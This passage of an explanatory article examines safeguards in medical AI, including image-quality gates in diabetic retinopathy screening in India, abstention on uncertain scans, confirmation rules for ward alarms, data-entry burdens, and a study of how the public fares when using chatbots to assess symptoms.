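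In India, staff using the same system took up to three photographs of each eye and, if all were unreadable, used drops to widen the pupils and tried again. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, examined one photograph from each of 4,537 patients at 45 sites. The gate rejected 947 (20.9%), while panels of ophthalmologists found 596 (13.1%) unreadable. At least 351 of the rejected photographs (37%) were therefore readable to the ophthalmologists. The paper does not specify whether the sampled photographs came from first or final attempts, so the share of patients the gate ultimately turned away could differ from 20.9%.

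The gate refused 32.5% of photographs from people over 60 and 14.9% of those from younger people, possibly because cloudy lenses and pupils that do not widen fully are more common with age. The system's sensitivity of 97.0% for severe disease applies only to readable photographs. Brant and colleagues explain that the gate was set to favour accuracy and that each institution could in principle adjust it. Relaxing it to match the ophthalmologists' overall rejection rate would let through about 78 more photographs in every 1,000, but Brant and colleagues do not report how accurate the software would be on those.

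A gate can also be too lenient. Few refusals are convenient for staff, but the software can then give results for images that human graders cannot read. Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, tested another company's software at a health centre in Punjab. Trained optometrists photographed 343 patients in a darkened room, after each had sat there for at least two minutes to let their pupils widen. Human graders could not read the images of 50 of the 686 eyes, but the software refused only four and gave results for the other 46, including every unreadable eye with a cataract.

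*Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* examined software that field workers used with handheld cameras in 20 regions of India. The software accepted about 35% of the unreadable images, and about 41% of the images it refused were readable. Moving the threshold for accepting images can reduce either kind of error but usually increases the other. Reducing both requires better photographs or a better quality check.

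Referral is also a weak safeguard if patients do not attend. In Punjab, the researchers tried to telephone 64 referred patients a month later and reached 28, of whom only nine had seen an ophthalmologist. Eleven said they had not gone because of the harvest. Retinal Physician cites a randomised trial in young people with diabetes in which everyone offered AI screening on the spot completed the eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye-care provider. When the system refuses an image, the patient gets no immediate result, and some patients may then not be examined at all.

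### Withholding uncertain answers

A quality gate judges the input. Abstention can also depend on the model's confidence in its answer, with the least certain cases going to a person. Two numbers describe how this works:

coverage = cases the system answers ÷ all cases

error rate on answered cases = errors among answered cases ÷ cases the system answers

Suppose a system makes 80 errors on 1,000 scans, and 50 of them are on the 200 scans where its predictions are least certain. If it withholds its answers on those 200, it makes 30 errors on the other 800. A doctor who takes five minutes per scan then needs about 17 hours to read the 200 scans left unanswered. The table adds a stricter setting, in which the system also withholds its answers on the 200 next least certain scans, which contain another 15 errors.

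| Scans withheld | Coverage | Errors among answered scans | Error rate on answered scans | Extra reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80 | 8% | None |
| 200 | 80% | 30 | 3.75% | 17 hours |
| 400 | 60% | 15 | 2.5% | 33 hours |

If the system withholds the 200 scans with the lowest confidence scores, clinicians spend 20 minutes reading for each error avoided. For the next 200, they spend 67 minutes per error. The benefit also depends on confidence scores tending to be lower for scans the system gets wrong. If it withheld 200 scans at random, they would contain about 16 errors, and the error rate on the remaining scans would stay at 8%.

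The patient's risk also depends on how often the doctor is wrong. If she misreads 10% of the 200 withheld scans, she adds 20 errors to the software's remaining 30, and the total falls from 80 to 50. If these scans are as hard for her as for the software, she misreads 50 of them, and the total stays at 80 despite 17 hours of work. This could easily happen with blurred scans, and repeating them would then be better than asking a doctor to read them.

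A threshold that works on clean inputs can fail on degraded ones. Suppose blur lowers the model's confidence so much that it withholds 500 scans instead of 200. The department then has 42 hours of reading and may abandon the system. Suppose instead that blur doubles the errors to 160 but the model remains confident, and the 200 scans it withholds contain only 40 of them. The other 800 scans then have 120 errors, a rate of 15%, although the reading list is no longer than usual. In Liu and colleagues' tests on degraded medical images, language models remained overconfident as their accuracy fell, which suggests that this danger is real. Hospitals should therefore test abstention on degraded scans and record both coverage and error rate.

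In a related arrangement for screening programmes, software settles only the images it classes as negative and passes the rest to people. Retinal Physician describes an evaluation of eight commercial systems on 201,438 English screening visits. The systems flagged between 23% and 74% of visits for human grading. England screens 2.2 million people each year, so the system that flagged the fewest visits would spare graders about 1.7 million visits a year, and the one that flagged the most would spare them about 572,000. All eight detected at least 95.8% of cases of the most advanced retinopathy, so they differed much more in how much work they left for people than in how much severe disease they missed.

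In Scotland, according to the same review, software could reduce manual grading to about 44% of visits while detecting 96.6% of cases with observable disease. These evaluations show that partial automation can save graders a lot of work. They do not establish that a model's confidence falls when a photograph is blurred, because the systems sent graders cases of suspected disease as well as doubtful images.

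### Waiting before an alarm

On a hospital ward, a monitor takes repeated readings, so software can wait for confirmation before it calls a nurse. Suppose that a single reading is falsely positive 5% of the time and detects 90% of real events. If errors are independent, the chance that three readings in a row are falsely positive is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. The chance that all three detect a real event is 0.9³, or 72.9%, and the alarm comes two readings later than it could have. A less strict rule could require only two positive readings out of three:

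| Positive readings required, out of three | False alarm when nothing is wrong | Event detected within three readings |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 14.3% | 99.9% |
| At least two | 0.73% | 97.2% |
| All three | 0.0125% | 72.9% |

Requiring two positive readings out of three looks like the best compromise here. The strict rule, which requires three positives in a row, is also more likely to detect a longer event, with a probability of 87.5% over five readings. Whether the delay matters depends on the time between readings. Two extra readings take two minutes if the monitor measures every minute, but eight hours if a nurse records vital signs every four hours.

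With one reading a minute, a 5% false-positive rate produces 72 false positives per patient per day. Requiring three positive readings in a row before sounding an alarm would reduce false alarms to about one every five or six days, if the errors were independent.

Errors in successive readings are usually not independent. A loose electrode that causes one false reading will probably still be loose a minute later. If the chance of a false reading is 5%, and each false reading has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the chance of three in a row is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 3.2%, or 256 times the figure for independent errors. Suppose one set of three readings in 100 covers a real event, and a rule that requires three positive readings in a row detects 72.9% of events. About 98% of alarms would be genuine if errors were independent, but only about 19% would be with the loose electrode. That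 is only slightly better than the 15% for alarms based on single readings, if one reading in 100 falls during an event. Correlation also affects missed events. If a sensor cannot detect an event because the patient's heartbeat has an unusual shape, taking more readings from that sensor will not help.

Confirmation is more useful from a source that does not share the fault. A finger sensor that also measures the pulse could check an alarm from a loose chest electrode, although a patient who is shaking might disturb both. A person can also check alarms. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* describes a sepsis project that Duke University's health system began in 2016. Staff overwhelmed by notifications had learned to dismiss a simpler system's pop-up alerts. The new system sent more targeted alerts to rapid-response nurses, who then informed the doctors.

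That account explains why false alarms make a system less safe as well as more annoying. A nurse who dismisses pop-ups by habit will dismiss some correct ones. The account includes no count of alerts or missed cases, so it cannot show how many false alarms staff will tolerate. It also doesn't show how much of the work simply moved from the doctors to the rapid-response nurses.

### More fields and slower answers

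A developer can reduce missing values by making fields compulsory. Ten extra fields at six seconds each take one minute per patient, or half an hour per shift for a nurse who sees 30 patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *EHR usability gets F grade from nurses* reports a 2017 survey in which 8,638 nurses gave electronic health records usability ratings that amounted to an "F" and named them as a main cause of burnout. The survey is old and concerned whole record systems, not prediction models, but it suggests that few nurses would welcome more typing.

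Compulsory fields can also produce worse data. Suppose a nurse has not had time to count a patient's breathing rate, but the form will not close without one. She might type 16, a normal rate, intending to correct it later. The record now looks complete, so imputation, missingness indicators and missingness reliance all treat the invented number as a measurement. If the patient is breathing 32 times a minute, a model might have been more accurate with a blank. A "not measured" button would be quicker than inventing a number and would record that the value is missing.

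Slow processing creates a backlog when patients arrive faster than the system can handle them. A clinic that photographs both eyes of 30 patients an hour produces 60 images an hour. A defence that takes 20 seconds per image, like the smoothing example for chest films, can keep up. One that takes 90 seconds, without parallel processing, handles only 40 images an hour, so after three hours 60 images are waiting and the last patient must wait another hour and a half for a result.

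In Thailand, the delay arose because the software had to upload each image for processing and several clinics had poor internet connections. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that staff could screen only ten in the first two hours. A defence that sends several images per eye, or larger ones, would make such a delay worse. Google Research now advertises a diagnosis from its retinal system in "as little as two minutes", but the usual wait may be much longer in a clinic with a slow connection. *Effectiveness of AI-Based Tools in Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy* includes an Indian programme whose software works offline with a smartphone-based camera, which avoids the upload delay but limits the developer to models that can run on a small device.

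### Chatbots and the people who describe their symptoms

Poor usability can degrade the input even when no form or camera is involved. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), tested this with chatbots. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them to name possible conditions and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used an internet search or their own knowledge.

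When given the whole scenario, the chatbots alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, which press accounts reported as being right in nearly 95% of cases. They chose the right course of action in only 56.3%. Participants who used the chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action and significantly worse at naming conditions; the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

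Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, roughly 26 percentage points less often than when the models had the whole scenario. Participants' final answers included a relevant condition even less often, by at least another 34 points. Incomplete input therefore explains less than half of the total gap, even if it caused the entire first drop. It probably did not, because the models also misunderstood some messages, and in the direct test the researchers explicitly asked them for conditions.

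Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed, and in 7 of those they mentioned more symptoms later. Some participants asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed the reply. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. A patient cannot learn how to describe symptoms to a chatbot that responds so differently to small changes in wording.

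The participants were also poor at choosing among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in participants' final lists. A more accurate chatbot might therefore help less than one that presented fewer and clearer options.

Tests without people would have understated the problem. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases. Their results were unrelated to how hard real people found each scenario to diagnose. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on matching examination questions while its users scored below 20%.

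The participants were not ill. Real patients might describe their symptoms more fully because they can feel them, or less clearly if they are frightened. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so all three models are old. Newer models may well ask better questions, but the study's results are a good reason to test them with people before assuming so.

### Safeguards that also save work

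Some quality checks run while the patient is still in front of the camera. In *A deep learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy across the disease spectrum*, Dai, Wu and colleagues trained their system to assess image quality in real time. Such a system could alert a nurse that the edge of the retina is too dark, which is more useful than rejecting the photograph without a reason. If 200 of 1,000 photographs were unreadable and each retake had a 50% chance of success, up to two retakes per photograph would leave about 50 unreadable.

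Retakes cannot fix every photograph. In Punjab, 42% of the unreadable eyes had cataracts. If cataracts spoiled every retake for the same share of the 200 photographs, 84 would stay unreadable. Retakes would make three-quarters of the other 116 readable, leaving 113 unreadable in total instead of 50. For patients with cataracts, a prompt referral is better than a third photograph, and an eye doctor may also be able to treat the cataract.

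Duggal and colleagues report that agreement between their software and human graders on image quality rose from 0 to 0.74 (1 is perfect agreement) over about four and a half months, which they attribute to better photographs. The rise is doubtful evidence for training staff, because the overall agreement they report, 0.69, does not match their own counts of accepted and refused eyes, which give about 0.14. The darkened room and the training are still sensible, because they improve the photographs for human graders as well as for software.

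A system can ask a targeted question when a record or conversation lacks information, just as it can ask for a poor photograph to be retaken. The clinical calculators in *Unknown is not normal* requested a missing value only if it could change the decision, and a chatbot could do the same. For example, if a patient reports a severe headache, the chatbot could ask whether the pain came on suddenly, because the answer may determine whether the patient needs rest or an ambulance.

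Bean and colleagues likewise argue that chatbots for patients will need something like a doctor's skill at interviewing, because patients may not know which symptoms matter. More information did not always help in their study. In two of the 30 conversations, the model began with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. Developers should therefore check whether each extra question improves the patient's final decision, not only whether it makes the record more complete.
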